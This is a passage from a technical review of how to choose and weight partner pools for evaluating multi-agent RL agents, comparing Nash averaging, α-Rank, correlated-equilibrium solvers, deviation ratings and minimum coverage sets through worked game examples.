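Adding W to the pool by hand was the simplest way to expose the flawed agent, but equilibrium weights undo this. With equal weights, the flawed agent scores 0.25 per match and the random agent scores 25, so the flaw is obvious. With equilibrium weights, W has zero weight and both agents score 0. This is a drawback to the "include everything" argument, because easy opponents that can't harm the score, having no influence on it, also can't reveal anything through it.

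Li and Wellman defended low weights for flawed opponents by arguing that an agent is less likely to meet them, but that depends on where the agent will be used. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) examined nine games by repeatedly solving the payoff table for an equilibrium, then removing and counting the strategies with positive weight. The groups removed were small among the strongest strategies, large at middling or low skill, and small again among the very worst. Styles of play that beat one another in cycles are therefore most varied well below the equilibrium's skill level, and equilibrium weights exclude most of them.

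Human players show the same pattern. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) applied this and another measure to games from two online chess sites and found the most cycling among players with Elo ratings of 1300 to 1700, far below master level. An agent that plays the public will meet many players in this range.

A test doesn't have to include every weak strategy, however. Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. In their proof, players signal to each other through early moves while the result is still open, then win or lose according to a prearranged table. The researchers think people are unlikely to play this way. Leaving such strategies out does little harm to a test, but leaving out ordinary middling players could do a lot.

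Whether equilibrium partners are the plausible ones depends on which policies are in the pool. Suppose the pool contains A and B, and B beats A by 1. A missing policy, C, beats B by 10 and A by only 2. The pool's equilibrium puts all its weight on B, although a player could gain 10 by switching to C when both players use B, and only 2 when both use A. *Evaluating Strategy Exploration in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2021) reports large gains of this kind, called regrets, in experiments. It also constructs a game in which the pool's equilibrium has the largest regret of any combination of policies in the pool.

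### A minimum weight for every partner

In PSRO training, Lanctot and colleagues set a minimum probability for every policy because responses to equilibrium strategies may not generalise to parts of the game that no equilibrium reaches. For instance, a policy that never plays against W in training gets no practice at exploiting it.

Each policy's minimum probability is γ/(K+1), where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 and K+1 is the number of policies, numbered from 0 to K. With γ = 0.4 and 20 policies, the minimum is 0.4/20 = 0.02. The minimums add up to 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for the solver to distribute, so even a policy that beats all the others can have a probability of at most 0.62. In a test of 1,000 matches, the agent would play about 20 against each partner that the equilibrium leaves out.

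In the pool of rock, paper, scissors and W, γ = 0.4 gives W a weight of 0.1 and the other three 0.3 each. The random agent then scores 10 per match, and the flawed agent scores 0.1. The flaw is visible again, but always rock also scores 10, which shows a drawback of any average.

The choice of γ depends on the purpose. In Leduc poker, a small game with six cards, Lanctot and colleagues got closest to equilibrium with γ = 0.4 but did best against fixed opponents with γ = 0.1. They did not choose either value for testing. With 20 policies, using γ = 0.1 would lower the minimum to 0.005. For a fixed γ, the minimum also shrinks as the pool grows, to 0.01 for 40 policies at γ = 0.4.

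A minimum weight also breaks clone invariance, because every copy gets its own minimum. Ten copies of W in a pool of 20 would together hold at least 0.2 of the weight. An evaluator who uses a minimum therefore has to check for duplicates, which Nash averaging was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Reporting pairings or the worst result

A defender of equilibrium weights can drop the average and keep the list of partners with positive weight. Balduzzi and colleagues call these partners the "core agents". *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the list as a set of winners. If the evaluator reports the result against each listed partner, always rock scores 0, −100 and 100 while the random agent scores three zeros, so the two no longer look the same.

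Separate pairings don't help if one partner has all the weight, because the list then contains only that partner. They also don't expose the flawed agent, because W is not on the list. Ma and colleagues compute a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt or a group of users, so different agents can win in different contexts. That could lengthen the list if no single agent wins everywhere.

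Another way to lengthen the list of test partners is to solve the game, remove the partners that received weight, and solve again. Czarnecki and colleagues use this procedure to measure cycles, and Lanctot, Larson and colleagues use it to rank agents, but an evaluator could also take some test partners from each round. In the example, the first round would supply rock, paper and scissors, and the second would supply W. The procedure eventually reaches every member of the pool, so the evaluator must still decide how many rounds to use.

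Reporting the worst result needs no weights, and adding copies of a partner doesn't change it. It separates always rock, at −100, from the random agent, at 0. It doesn't separate the flawed agent from the random one, because in this pool the flaw makes the agent miss a gain rather than take a loss. Only the full row of pairings, with W included, distinguishes all three agents.

### When a copy carries information

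One objection to clone invariance comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many rankings into one. In an election, two voters with identical ballots should count as two votes. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues treat tasks as voters and argue that a method that ignores copies of tasks gives the evaluator no way to mark a task as important. They want ratings to ignore copies of agents but not copies of tasks.

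Liu and colleagues reply that this one-sided protection is not enough for public leaderboards, where anyone can submit the same prompt many times. Balduzzi and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection by acknowledging that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights.

Whether copies should affect a score depends on why they are in the pool. In the example with rock entered twice, the score of 1/4 for always playing paper is an error if the second rock is an accident of how someone assembled the pool. If half the opponents that the agent will meet play rock, 1/4 is the correct expected score and the equilibrium's 0 is misleading. Copies in PSRO pools are mostly accidental, since a repeated response reflects the training process and not how common a partner is. In a pool sampled from actual users, removing duplicates discards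 data about who those users are. An evaluator who has estimates of how often each kind of partner occurs can remove accidental copies first and then weight the remaining partners by those frequencies.

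## Weighting partners by α-Rank

α-Rank gives a partner weight if it would persist in a population whose members copy whatever earns more, whereas Nash averaging gives weight to partners that belong to an equilibrium of the payoff table. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) proposed the method in *α-Rank* for ranking agents in games with any number of players, including general-sum games. Marris and colleagues call the result a mass rating because a strategy's rating is its share of the weight, not a payoff. An evaluator can use these shares as test weights. Coverage means the same as it did for Nash averaging.

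### From mutants to weights

The simplest version applies to symmetric two-player games such as rock-paper-scissors. It models a population of m individuals who all play the same strategy, called the resident. Very rarely, one individual switches to another strategy at random and becomes a mutant. The others may then copy the mutant, or the mutant may copy them, and the strategy that earns more is more likely to spread. Mutations are so rare that the mutant strategy has either died out or taken over the whole population before the next one appears. The probability that it takes over is

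ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

Here Δ is the mutant's payoff against the resident minus the resident's payoff against the mutant. The ranking intensity α sets how strongly payoff differences affect copying. If Δ is zero, ρ is 1/m. Each time the number of mutants changes, the odds that it rises rather than falls are e^(αΔ) to 1. So ρ equals the probability that a gambler who starts with one chip, and has the same odds of winning each one-chip bet, reaches m chips before running out.

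With m = 50 and α = 0.1, a paper mutant among rock players earns 1 while they earn −1, so Δ = 2 and the mutant takes over with probability 0.18. A scissors mutant among rock players has Δ = −2 and takes over about once in 100,000 attempts. A mutant that ties with the residents takes over with probability 0.02.

With n strategies, each mutant plays a random one of the other n − 1, so the population moves from its current strategy to any particular other strategy with probability ρ/(n − 1) per mutation. These probabilities form a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. The α-Rank weights are the chain's stationary distribution, which is the long-run share of time the population spends at each strategy and makes the flow into each strategy equal the flow out. In rock-paper-scissors, the three moves have interchangeable positions in the cycle, so each gets a weight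 of 1/3 for any α.

If a game has more than two players, or its players have different roles, each player gets a separate population. A state of the chain is a combination of strategies, one per population, and only one population changes at a time. Δ becomes the mutant's payoff minus the resident's, with the other populations held fixed. The factor 1/(n − 1) becomes 1 divided by the number of available single-player switches.

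This version gives weights to combinations, but an evaluator needs weights for partners. The evaluator can add up the weights of all the combinations that include a partner, but this discards information about who plays with whom. For example, in the game Battle of the Sexes, two people prefer different outings but would rather be together than apart. At large α, Omidshafiei and colleagues find that half the weight is on both going to the opera and half on both going to the movies. Adding up these weights gives a pool of half opera-goers and half movie-goers. An agent that always chooses the opera would miss its partner in half its matches, although such mismatches have practically no weight in the α-Rank solution.

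### What the weights mean when α is large

At α = 0, payoffs have no effect, so every strategy gets equal weight. As α grows, a strategy that earns less becomes less likely to take over the population. Omidshafiei and colleagues recommend starting with a small α and raising it exponentially until the ranking stops changing.

A graph of the combinations shows where the weight ends up. It has an arrow from one combination to another whenever a single player can make that switch without earning less. In some groups of combinations, every member can be reached from every other by following arrows, but no arrow leads out, so selection cannot leave the group once it enters. At large α, nearly all the weight lies in these groups, which Omidshafiei and colleagues call Markov–Conley chains. A group may be a single combination, which is then a Nash equilibrium without randomisation, or a cycle.

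When α is large, the sizes of the payoffs no longer matter within a cycle. Omidshafiei and colleagues altered the payoffs of rock-paper-scissors so that the Nash equilibrium played rock 1/16 of the time, paper 5/8 and scissors 5/16. At intermediate values of α, the population played paper most often. At large α, the weights returned to 1/3 each, because every move still beats one other and loses to one other.

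### The case against Nash, and the cost

Omidshafiei and colleagues argue that equilibria describe the behavior of populations poorly. Many models of learning and evolution keep cycling and never settle at a Nash equilibrium. α-Rank retains the strategies in such a cycle. A general-sum game can also have many equilibria, and there is no agreed way to choose among them. The α-Rank chain has only one stationary distribution, because with finite payoffs and finite α every mutant has some chance of taking over. Adding small perturbations to make the answer unique is an older idea. Wellman and colleagues note that Peyton Young proposed it in 1993 to select equilibria in his work on how conventions evolve.

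They also favor α-Rank because of its computing time. No known method finds Nash equilibria efficiently in all general-sum games, whereas α-Rank's computing time grows at most with the cube of the number of strategy combinations. However, that number grows exponentially with the number of players. If each player has four strategies, four players have 256 combinations and ten have more than a million.

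Yang, Tutunov and colleagues (2020), in *α^α-Rank*, objected that calling the method tractable hides this growth. They estimated that building the chain for 20 players with eight strategies each would cost about a trillion dollars at cloud-computing prices, even if all the payoffs were given. Nash averaging avoids the problem only because it is for two players. Any method that needs a full payoff table has to fill in the same number of combinations.

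Yang and colleagues' first variant searches for the stationary distribution by making repeated small corrections. Each correction uses one randomly chosen combination, so the computer never has to store the whole chain. The worst-case running time is still exponential. A second variant starts with a few strategies per player and adds best responses to the top-ranked combination, much as double oracle does. It repeats the search from several starting points because a bad start can lead it to miss the best strategies. In a driving simulation with five cars and five driving styles, both variants found the combination known in advance to be best, in which all five cars drive sensibly. The largest test had about 33 million combinations. Both variants make it feasible to rank larger pools, but they are designed to compute the same weights, so those weights have the same properties as before.

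### Entering rock twice

Nash averaging gave the same scores in rock-paper-scissors whether rock appeared once or twice. α-Rank does not. With four entries, each mutation picks one of the other three with probability 1/3. At large α, a mutant that beats the residents takes over almost surely, one that loses almost never does, and one that ties does so with probability 1/m. The chain's probabilities of moving are then:

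| Population now plays | To rock | To rock (copy) | To paper | To scissors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | – | 1/(3m) | 1/3 | 0 |
| Rock (copy) | 1/(3m) | – | 1/3 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | – | 1/3 |
| Scissors | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | – |

Let r be the weight of each rock, p the weight of paper and s the weight of scissors. Moves between the two rocks cancel out, so the weights don't depend on the population size m. Each rock gains s/3 from scissors and loses r/3 to paper, so r = s. Paper gains r/3 from each rock and loses p/3 to scissors, so p = 2r. The weights must add up to 1, so the two rocks and scissors get 1/5 each and paper gets 2/5.

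The copy raises the combined weight of the rocks and the weight of paper from 1/3 to 2/5 each, and cuts the weight of scissors to 1/5. A scissors population is now replaced sooner because more of the mutants that appear in it play rock, while a paper population lasts longer because fewer of its mutants play scissors. With ten copies of rock, the rocks together and paper would each have 48 per cent of the weight, and scissors would have 5 per cent.

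Under the new weights, an agent that always plays paper averages 1/5, one that always plays scissors averages 0, and one that always plays rock averages −1/5. All three score 0 under Nash averaging. Paper averaged 1/4 under equal weights, so α-Rank removes only a little of the distortion. An evaluator who uses α-Rank therefore has to look for duplicates before computing the weights.

α-Rank is steadier with some near-copies. If the second rock loses only 0.9 to paper instead of 1, the Nash weights drop the original rock altogether, but the large-α weights stay at 1/5 each because paper still beats both. If the second rock instead beats the original by a tiny margin, the same kind of calculation gives it 3/10 and the original 1/10. Their combined weight stays at 2/5, and both remain in the test.

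### A stag hunt with two answers

In a stag hunt, two players each decide whether to hunt stag or hare. Suppose each earns 4 if both hunt stag, a hare hunter always earns 3, and a player who hunts stag alone earns 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A player who switches alone loses 1 if both were hunting stag and 3 if both were hunting hare. If one player hunts stag and the other hunts hare, the hare hunter gains 1 by switching to stag, and the stag hunter gains 3 by switching to hare.

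Under the takeover formula with one population per player, a mutation that gains Δ is e^(α(m−1)Δ) times as likely to take over as the reverse mutation. The players are interchangeable, so the flows between any two neighbouring combinations must balance. Compared with either mixed combination, joint stag hunting therefore has e^(α(m−1)) times the weight and joint hare hunting has e^(3α(m−1)) times the weight. Joint hare hunting thus has e^(2α(m−1)) times the weight of joint stag hunting. For m = 50 and α = 0.1, this ratio is about 18,000, and joint hare hunting has more than 99.99 per cent of the total weight.

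Researchers also use a version with infinite α. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2019) describes it as setting α to infinity and then adding a small perturbation to every possible switch, so that the chain can still leave any combination. The size of a loss no longer matters, so the loss of 1 and the loss of 3 count equally. If the perturbation is the same for every switch, the two equilibria are equally hard to leave, and each gets half the weight as the perturbation shrinks.

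An agent that always hunts stag would average almost 0 against the finite-α partners and 2 against the infinite-α partners. The finite-α test would also almost never show whether an agent cooperates with a willing stag hunter. If hunting stag together paid more than 6 each, finite α would favour stag, because a player would then lose more by leaving stag than by leaving hare. The infinite-α version would still split the weight evenly. α-Rank gives a unique answer only once the version and its noise are fixed, so an evaluator who reports the weights should report those settings as well.

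The single-population version gives a third result, in which hare gets all the weight at large α. Its Δ compares only the payoffs stag and hare get against each other, 0 and 3, so raising the payoff for hunting stag together from 4 to 1,000 would not change this result. This makes it a poor source of test partners for games in which players can gain by coordinating, even when the game is symmetric.

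### Training responses for an α-Rank pool

α-Rank can also replace the Nash equilibrium inside the PSRO loop. Muller, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019), in *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning*, showed that ordinary best responses may then fail to find the policies that α-Rank would favour in the full game. Their counterexample is a symmetric zero-sum game with five strategies. The table shows the row player's payoffs, with numbers chosen to fit their general form:

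| | A | B | C | D | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −10 | 1 | 10 | −0.1 |
| B | 10 | 0 | −100 | 1 | −0.1 |
| C | −1 | 100 | 0 | −10 | −0.1 |
| D | −10 | −1 | 10 | 0 | −0.1 |
| X | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

X beats every other strategy, so α-Rank gives it all the weight in the full game. Suppose the pool starts with C. The best response to C is D, which then takes all the weight. The best response to D is A, which then takes all the weight, and the best response to A is B. With A, B, C and D in the pool, the large-α weights are 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. (Muller and colleagues print 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6, which do not balance the chain's flows, but their conclusion holds with either set.) Against this mixture, C earns 38.7 on average because of its huge win over B, while X earns 0.1. The oracle returns C, which is already in the pool, so the loop stops without finding X.

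Nash weights would have avoided this failure, because no member of the pool can earn more than 0 against them, while X earns 0.1. The proof that double oracle ends at an equilibrium relies on this property, which α-Rank weights lack.

Muller and colleagues therefore changed the oracle. Their preference-based best response is the strategy that beats the largest share of the weighted pool, regardless of the margin. In a symmetric two-player game, the score of a candidate σ is

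score(σ) = Σ_i π_i × [1 if σ earns more against i than i earns against σ, otherwise 0]

where π_i is the α-Rank weight of pool member i. In the example, X scores 1 and none of the others scores more than 0.4, so X enters the pool. In games with one population per player, a candidate scores for each weighted combination in which the player would gain by switching to it. The oracle does this separately for every group that selection cannot leave, and may return a new strategy for each player and each group.

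The convergence results assume that the oracle finds the true maximum. Symmetric two-player games with a single population have only one group that selection cannot leave, and Muller and colleagues proved that the pool ends up containing at least a cycle from it. For games with more populations, they gave a three-player example in which the loop stops before reaching any such group, because a player would first have to adopt an intermediate strategy that scores worse than one already in the pool. They fixed this by allowing the oracle to return only strategies that are new to the pool and have a positive score. With that rule, the pool ends up containing at least one such group in full in any finite game.

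Standard reinforcement learning maximises average payoff rather than the share of partners beaten. The two goals agree in symmetric two-player games whose only payoffs are 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and in symmetric games where the payoff depends only on the difference in strength between the players. Muller and colleagues also compared the two oracles in randomly generated games with up to five players and 30 strategies each, where they could compute both exactly. The preference-based oracle consistently found more of the strategies that α-Rank favours.

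### Survival is not coverage

α-Rank's weights measure how long a strategy survives among the others in the pool. This can preserve more variety than Nash weights do. Muller and colleagues proved that in symmetric two-player zero-sum games, the strategies with positive α-Rank weight include all those used by at least one Nash equilibrium. In real pools, though, few strategies may survive. Omidshafiei and colleagues applied the method to several sets of trained agents, with these results at large α:

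| Pool | Size | Number with a weight of 0.01 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the Go program AlphaGo | 7 programs | 1 |
| Snapshots of AlphaZero learning chess | 56 snapshots | 6 |
| Simulated two-a-side football | 10 agents | 6 |
| Leduc poker, three PSRO policies per player | 9 combinations | 1 |

In the chess pool, maximum-entropy Nash also gave weight only to recent snapshots. In the poker pool, all the weight went to the combination of the players' earliest policies, so a test with these weights would omit every policy that later rounds of PSRO had added. An agent might behave differently against the omitted partners, but the calculation does not measure the agent's behaviour.

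A more recent application shows how much the choice of α matters. Koliou and Vouros (2025), in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics*, trained agents in 11 styles of play for a game in which two players colour a map together without giving neighbouring blocks the same colour. The top combination of styles, out of 121, had a weight of 0.42 at α = 2 and all the weight at α = 10. The same pair of styles with the players swapped was not among the top six, even though both players chose from the same list. Average payoffs differed by only hundredths of a point between some styles, so simulation noise may have decided the order. The smaller these gaps are, the more simulations a reliable ranking needs.

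Lowering α restores weight to weak partners. If the losing move W is added to rock-paper-scissors and m stays at 50, W has a weight of about 0.00002 at α = 0.1 and 0.11 at α = 0.01. A test at α = 0.01 would expose the agent that keeps playing W after seeing it once. But this departs from the recommended procedure of raising α until the ranking settles, and W gains weight only because selection is weaker. The evaluator could instead set W's weight directly and would then know why it had that value.

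A partner's survival can also depend on exploiting others. In the one-round prisoner's dilemma, Muller and colleagues report that α-Rank gives weight only to mutual defection. The same happens in the ten-round game with Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Always Defect outscores either of the others when they meet, so it gets all the weight in the single-population version at large α. With one population per player, mutual Tit for Tat is an equilibrium but does not last, because Always Cooperate ties with Tit for Tat and can replace it by chance in one population. Defectors can then take over the other population, and mutual defection again ends up with all the weight. If Tit for Tat were the agent under test, every partner would be a defector, so the evaluator would see it retaliate but never sustain cooperation.

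## Games where partners can gain together

The guarantees behind PSRO and Nash averaging depend on properties of equilibria that hold in two-player zero-sum games but can fail when partners can gain together. Nash weights can favour defectors in the prisoner's dilemma, as α-Rank's do. Coverage still means the number of distinct behaviours a pool brings out of the agent, except where a method below counts best responses instead.

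### Several equilibria and no rule for choosing

*Multi-Agent Training beyond Zero-Sum with Correlated Equilibrium Meta-Solvers* (Marris, Muller and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of two drivers who meet at a junction and each either go or wait. Suppose that each driver gets a payoff of −10 for a crash, 1 for going alone and 0 for waiting. The game has three Nash equilibria. In the first, one driver goes and the other waits, and in the second they swap roles. In the third, each driver goes with probability 1/11, which makes going and waiting equally good for the other. On average, both drivers then wait in 100 of every 121 encounters and crash in one, and each has an average payoff of 0.

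The equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are equally good and interchangeable, but the equilibria at the junction are neither. If each driver plays its part of the equilibrium it prefers, both go and they crash. An agent that always goes earns 1 against a partner from the first equilibrium and −10 against a partner from the second, so its score depends on which equilibrium the evaluator's solver returns. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. α-Rank avoids this problem by building a choice into its model of mutation, and the stag hunt showed how much that choice depends on the settings.

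One argument for α-Rank is that no efficient method is known for finding equilibria in general-sum games. This is also true of approximate equilibria. In 2009 Chen, Deng and Teng showed that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no algorithm can approximate equilibria to any desired accuracy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the game and the accuracy required.

### A loop that may never find cooperation

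In this version of the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, the oracle can choose only among Always Cooperate, Always Defect and Tit for Tat. Payoffs are match totals, ten times the per-round figures given earlier, so mutual Tit for Tat earns each player 20 and mutual defection earns each 10.

Suppose both players' pools start with Always Defect. Always Defect earns 10 against itself, while Tit for Tat earns 9 against it and Always Cooperate earns 0. None of these policies does better than Always Defect, so the loop stops at once. A wider search wouldn't help. Each cooperative move against a partner that always defects earns 1 less than defecting, so no policy in the full game can earn more than 10.

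Some policies do tie at 10, including a version of Tit for Tat that defects in the first round and then copies its partner. Adding it to the pool would be useful because a player can earn 19 against it by cooperating until the last round. If it had enough weight in the pool, the next response would probably cooperate. However, the stopping test excludes it because it earns no more than Always Defect.

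If the pool starts with only Tit for Tat, the result depends on how the program handles ties, because Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both earn 20 against Tit for Tat. Under the strict stopping test, the loop ends with Tit for Tat alone. A program that adds the oracle's response even when it ties may add Always Cooperate. Every pairing in the pool then earns 20, so any weights form an equilibrium. If Always Cooperate has weight q, Always Defect earns 30q + 12(1 − q), which exceeds 20 only when q is above 4/9. The oracle therefore adds Always Defect if the solver weights the two policies equally, but not if it leaves most of the weight on Tit for Tat.

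| Starting policy | Tie rule and weights | Final pool |
|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | Any | Always Defect |
| Always Cooperate | Any | Always Cooperate, Always Defect |
| Tit for Tat | Ties end the loop | Tit for Tat |
| Tit for Tat | Tie adds Always Cooperate, q at most 4/9 | Tit for Tat, Always Cooperate |
| Tit for Tat | Tie adds Always Cooperate, q above 4/9 | All three |

Only the last of these pools includes a cooperator the agent could exploit, a defector it should resist and a reciprocator it could respond to. The first has no cooperators, so Always Defect and the version of Tit for Tat that defects first both score 10, and the evaluator can't tell an agent that would return cooperation from one that never would. In a pool of Tit for Tat alone, Tit for Tat and Always Cooperate both score 20, so the evaluator can't tell which of them would retaliate. The pool of Always Cooperate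 and Always Defect shows whether an agent exploits cooperators and resists defectors, but neither partner reacts to what the agent does, so the evaluator can't see whether the agent can restore cooperation after a lapse.

### Correlating the players' choices

A traffic light solves the drivers' problem by telling one to go and the other to wait. Correlated equilibrium generalises this idea. A trusted device draws a combination of strategies from a distribution σ that everyone knows, then privately tells each player its own part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player gains by disobeying. For every player p, every recommendation a and every alternative a′,

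Σ over others' strategies b of σ(a, b) × [u_p(a′, b) − u_p(a, b)] ≤ 0

At the junction, a device that picks one driver at random to go meets this condition, because a driver told to wait would lose 10 by going and one told to go would lose 1 by waiting. Each driver earns 0.5 on average. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a player must decide whether to obey before hearing the recommendation. This requirement is weaker, so more distributions satisfy it. A Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the players' recommendations are independent.

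The conditions are linear in σ, so a computer can find a solution in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Usually there are many solutions, and Marris and colleagues propose choosing the one that maximises 1 − Σσ², which measures how evenly the probability is spread, so that the solver's answer is unique. They acknowledge that players might still not agree on this rule, so a tester can't assume that partners in the field would settle on the same solution.

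Their method, joint PSRO, uses such a solver to set the weights. Before each match, the device recommends one whole policy to each player, so the players' choices are correlated. In the coarse version, the oracle trains one new policy for each player against the other players' policies, drawn jointly from σ. In the full version, it trains one response for each policy that the device might recommend to the player, against the other players' policies drawn from σ given that recommendation.

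Marris and colleagues prove that, for any number of players and with exact responses, the coarse version converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium of the full game, and the full version converges to a correlated equilibrium. The proof is essentially the same as for double oracle, and convergence can again take exponential time in the worst case.

The researchers tested the method with exact oracles. In Trade Comm, two players share a payoff and must find a compatible trade. With three items, every exact coarse correlated solver reached the best possible total payoff, while the usual PSRO solvers did poorly. Several solvers also reached equilibrium, to within numerical accuracy, in three-player Kuhn poker, which has two actions per player. These tests measured payoffs and distance from equilibrium. The researchers also suggest counting the distinct policies found, but warn that new policies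 aren't always useful.

The convergence proof doesn't guarantee coverage. A pool that starts with Always Defect still stops growing at once, since mutual defection is also a correlated equilibrium. Marris and colleagues note that reaching an equilibrium doesn't imply high payoffs, and that a solver seeking the highest total payoff should choose at random among tied equilibria so that the loop doesn't stall. Random choice doesn't help when the pool has one policy, because there is only one equilibrium. In the one-round dilemma, correlation can't produce cooperation even if the pool contains both moves, because a player told to cooperate would always defect. The researchers consider it a strength that such dominated strategies are excluded, because this narrows the search, but it also gives zero weight to partners like the losing move W in rock-paper-scissors.

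An evaluator who draws partners from σ must also decide what to tell the agent under test. Suppose the partner at the junction obeys the traffic light but the agent can't see the light. The partner goes half the time, so an agent that always waits earns 0 and one that always goes earns −4.5. No agent can earn the equilibrium payoff of 0.5 without the signal.

### Rating strategies by the gain from deviating

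Nash averaging ignores duplicates only in two-player zero-sum games, and even there its entropy rule can let them back in. In *Deviation Ratings*, Marris and colleagues extend clone invariance to any number of players by fixing the players' gains from deviating and leaving the choice of equilibrium open. The gain for a player who ignores the device and always plays a′ is

δ_p(a′) = Σ over combinations (a, b) of σ(a, b) × [u_p(a′, b) − u_p(a, b)]

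The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose σ to make the largest gain, across all players and strategies, as small as possible.
2. Take the strategies that prevent this maximum from going lower, and freeze their gains as their ratings.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies, keeping the frozen gains fixed, until every strategy has a rating.

Each pass solves a linear program and freezes at least one strategy. No rating is above zero, because every finite game has a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating.

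In the three-policy dilemma, the resulting device recommends mutual defection with probability 8/9 and mutual Tit for Tat with probability 1/9. A player who obeys earns 11.1 on average. Always playing Tit for Tat or always defecting earns 10.2, so both have a rating of about −0.9. Always Cooperate earns 2.2 and has a rating of −8.9. Mutual Tit for Tat has twice the payoff of mutual defection, but a player who defects when told to play Tit for Tat loses 8, so a small probability of that outcome is enough to deter defection. A player who plays Tit for Tat when told to defect loses only 1, so deterring that takes a much larger probability of mutual defection. This game is an exception to the tendency Marris and colleagues expect, in which the strictest equilibria have higher payoffs.

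The procedure is clone-invariant because it minimises gains, and adding copies of a strategy doesn't change which gains are achievable. A copy offers the same gain as the original under every σ, and the device can divide the original's probability among the copies without changing anyone's gain. The result is therefore the same with and without copies, for any number of players. A maximum-entropy rule is not clone-invariant because it depends on σ itself, which has more entries to spread probability over once copies are added.

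The earlier example, in which A and B tie and both beat C and D, shows the difference. Nash averaging ranked C above D until adding two copies of B reversed the order. The deviation ratings are −0.8 for C and −0.6 for D, with or without the copies, because the later passes put all the weight on B, the opponent against which C does worst. C's original Nash average was −0.5, so the two methods can disagree even in a zero-sum game if it has several equilibria.

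Marris and colleagues tested deviation ratings on a version of rock-paper-scissors in which both players lose 8 if they choose the same move. An average over the basic moves and one equilibrium mixture ranks rock first, but when most of the sampled policies play close to paper, the average ranks scissors first. The deviation ratings stay equal in both cases. Marris and colleagues also apply the ratings to language models.

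In another test, they started with eight random policies per player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. Selecting by deviation rating brought the pool closer to an equilibrium of the full game in both a zero-sum and a general-sum game, while selecting by average payoff did so only in the zero-sum game. This supports using deviation ratings to choose members that can form an equilibrium, which is a different aim from choosing members that draw out varied behaviour.

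An evaluator also can't use the ratings alone to decide how often to use each partner, since different devices can give the same ratings. If the dilemma's table contains two copies of Tit for Tat, the device can put their one-ninth of the probability on either copy or split it between them. An evaluator who wants test weights needs a further rule, such as maximum entropy. In this example, every such rule would leave out Always Cooperate.

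### Why a worst-case partner only sabotages

When two players share a payoff, a partner that minimises the agent's payoff also minimises its own. Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents prepare dishes together, is a common test environment for this kind of game. If a partner blocks the only corridor for the whole episode, every agent scores zero, so the scores don't show which agents cook better.

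Measuring the agent's regret helps with this extreme case. A partner that blocks every agent causes no regret, because no agent could have done better. But choosing partners for high regret can still favour bad partners, as *ROTATE* (Wang, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small game. The partner chooses X or Y and the agent chooses A or B. If the partner chooses X, both earn 5 whatever the agent does. If it chooses Y, both earn 1 with A and 0 with B. An agent that plays A with probability p has no regret with X and a regret of 1 − p with Y. The partner that maximises regret therefore chooses Y, even though every agent earns less with Y than with X.

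### One partner for each response an agent needs

Coverage can also mean the range of responses that partners call for. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) defines a coverage set as a set of agent policies that contains a best response to every possible partner. It is a minimum coverage set if removing any member would leave some partner without a best response. A matching partner pool has, for each member of the set, one partner to which that member is a best response. The pool can be much smaller than the set of all partners because many partners share a best response.

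The researchers developed the idea for cooperative games, though they say it applies more widely. In the three-policy dilemma, Always Defect is the best response to both Always Defect and Always Cooperate. Tit for Tat is a best response to itself, and it never earns less than Always Cooperate. The minimum set is therefore Always Defect and Tit for Tat, and an agent needs both responses against a pool of those two policies. Always Cooperate adds nothing to the pool by this measure, although it is the partner that would show whether an agent exploits someone who never retaliates. The measure therefore captures what an agent must be able to do, but can leave out behaviours that matter to the evaluator.

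Finding the set exactly means checking every possible partner, so Rahman and colleagues approximate it with an algorithm called L-BRDiv. It trains a fixed number of pairs, each with a partner policy and an agent policy. The two policies in a pair are trained to get the highest payoff they can together, and this must be higher than the payoff either gets with a member of another pair. The algorithm learns how heavily to penalise violations of this condition. Two earlier methods, BRDiv and LIPO, use a fixed penalty on payoffs between members of different pairs.

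A fixed penalty can exclude partners that the set should include. In one test, two agents each walk to a corner of a grid. They earn 10 if they meet at corner A or B and 8 if they meet at C or D. A mismatch of A with B, or of C with D, earns nothing, but any other mismatch earns 6. A partner that goes to C does fairly well with an agent that goes to A, so a penalty on payoffs from mismatches counts against including it.

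| Game | Size of minimum set | Found by L-BRDiv | Found by BRDiv and LIPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated game with three actions | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Meeting at corners, equal rewards | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Meeting at corners, unequal rewards | 4 | 4 | Fewer than 4 |
| Collecting three objects together | 6 | 4 or 5 | Fewer than L-BRDiv |

Rahman and colleagues ran each method with four random seeds. In the last game, whose six members correspond to the six orders in which two agents can collect the objects, L-BRDiv found five members in three runs and four in the other. They then trained agents on each pool and paired those agents with hand-written partners. The agents trained on L-BRDiv's pools earned more in every game except the one with equal rewards, where BRDiv's earned slightly more. Finding more members of the set was thus associated with better results with new partners. The researchers could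 count the members found only because they already knew the full set in these small games.

### Partners the agent handles badly but could work with

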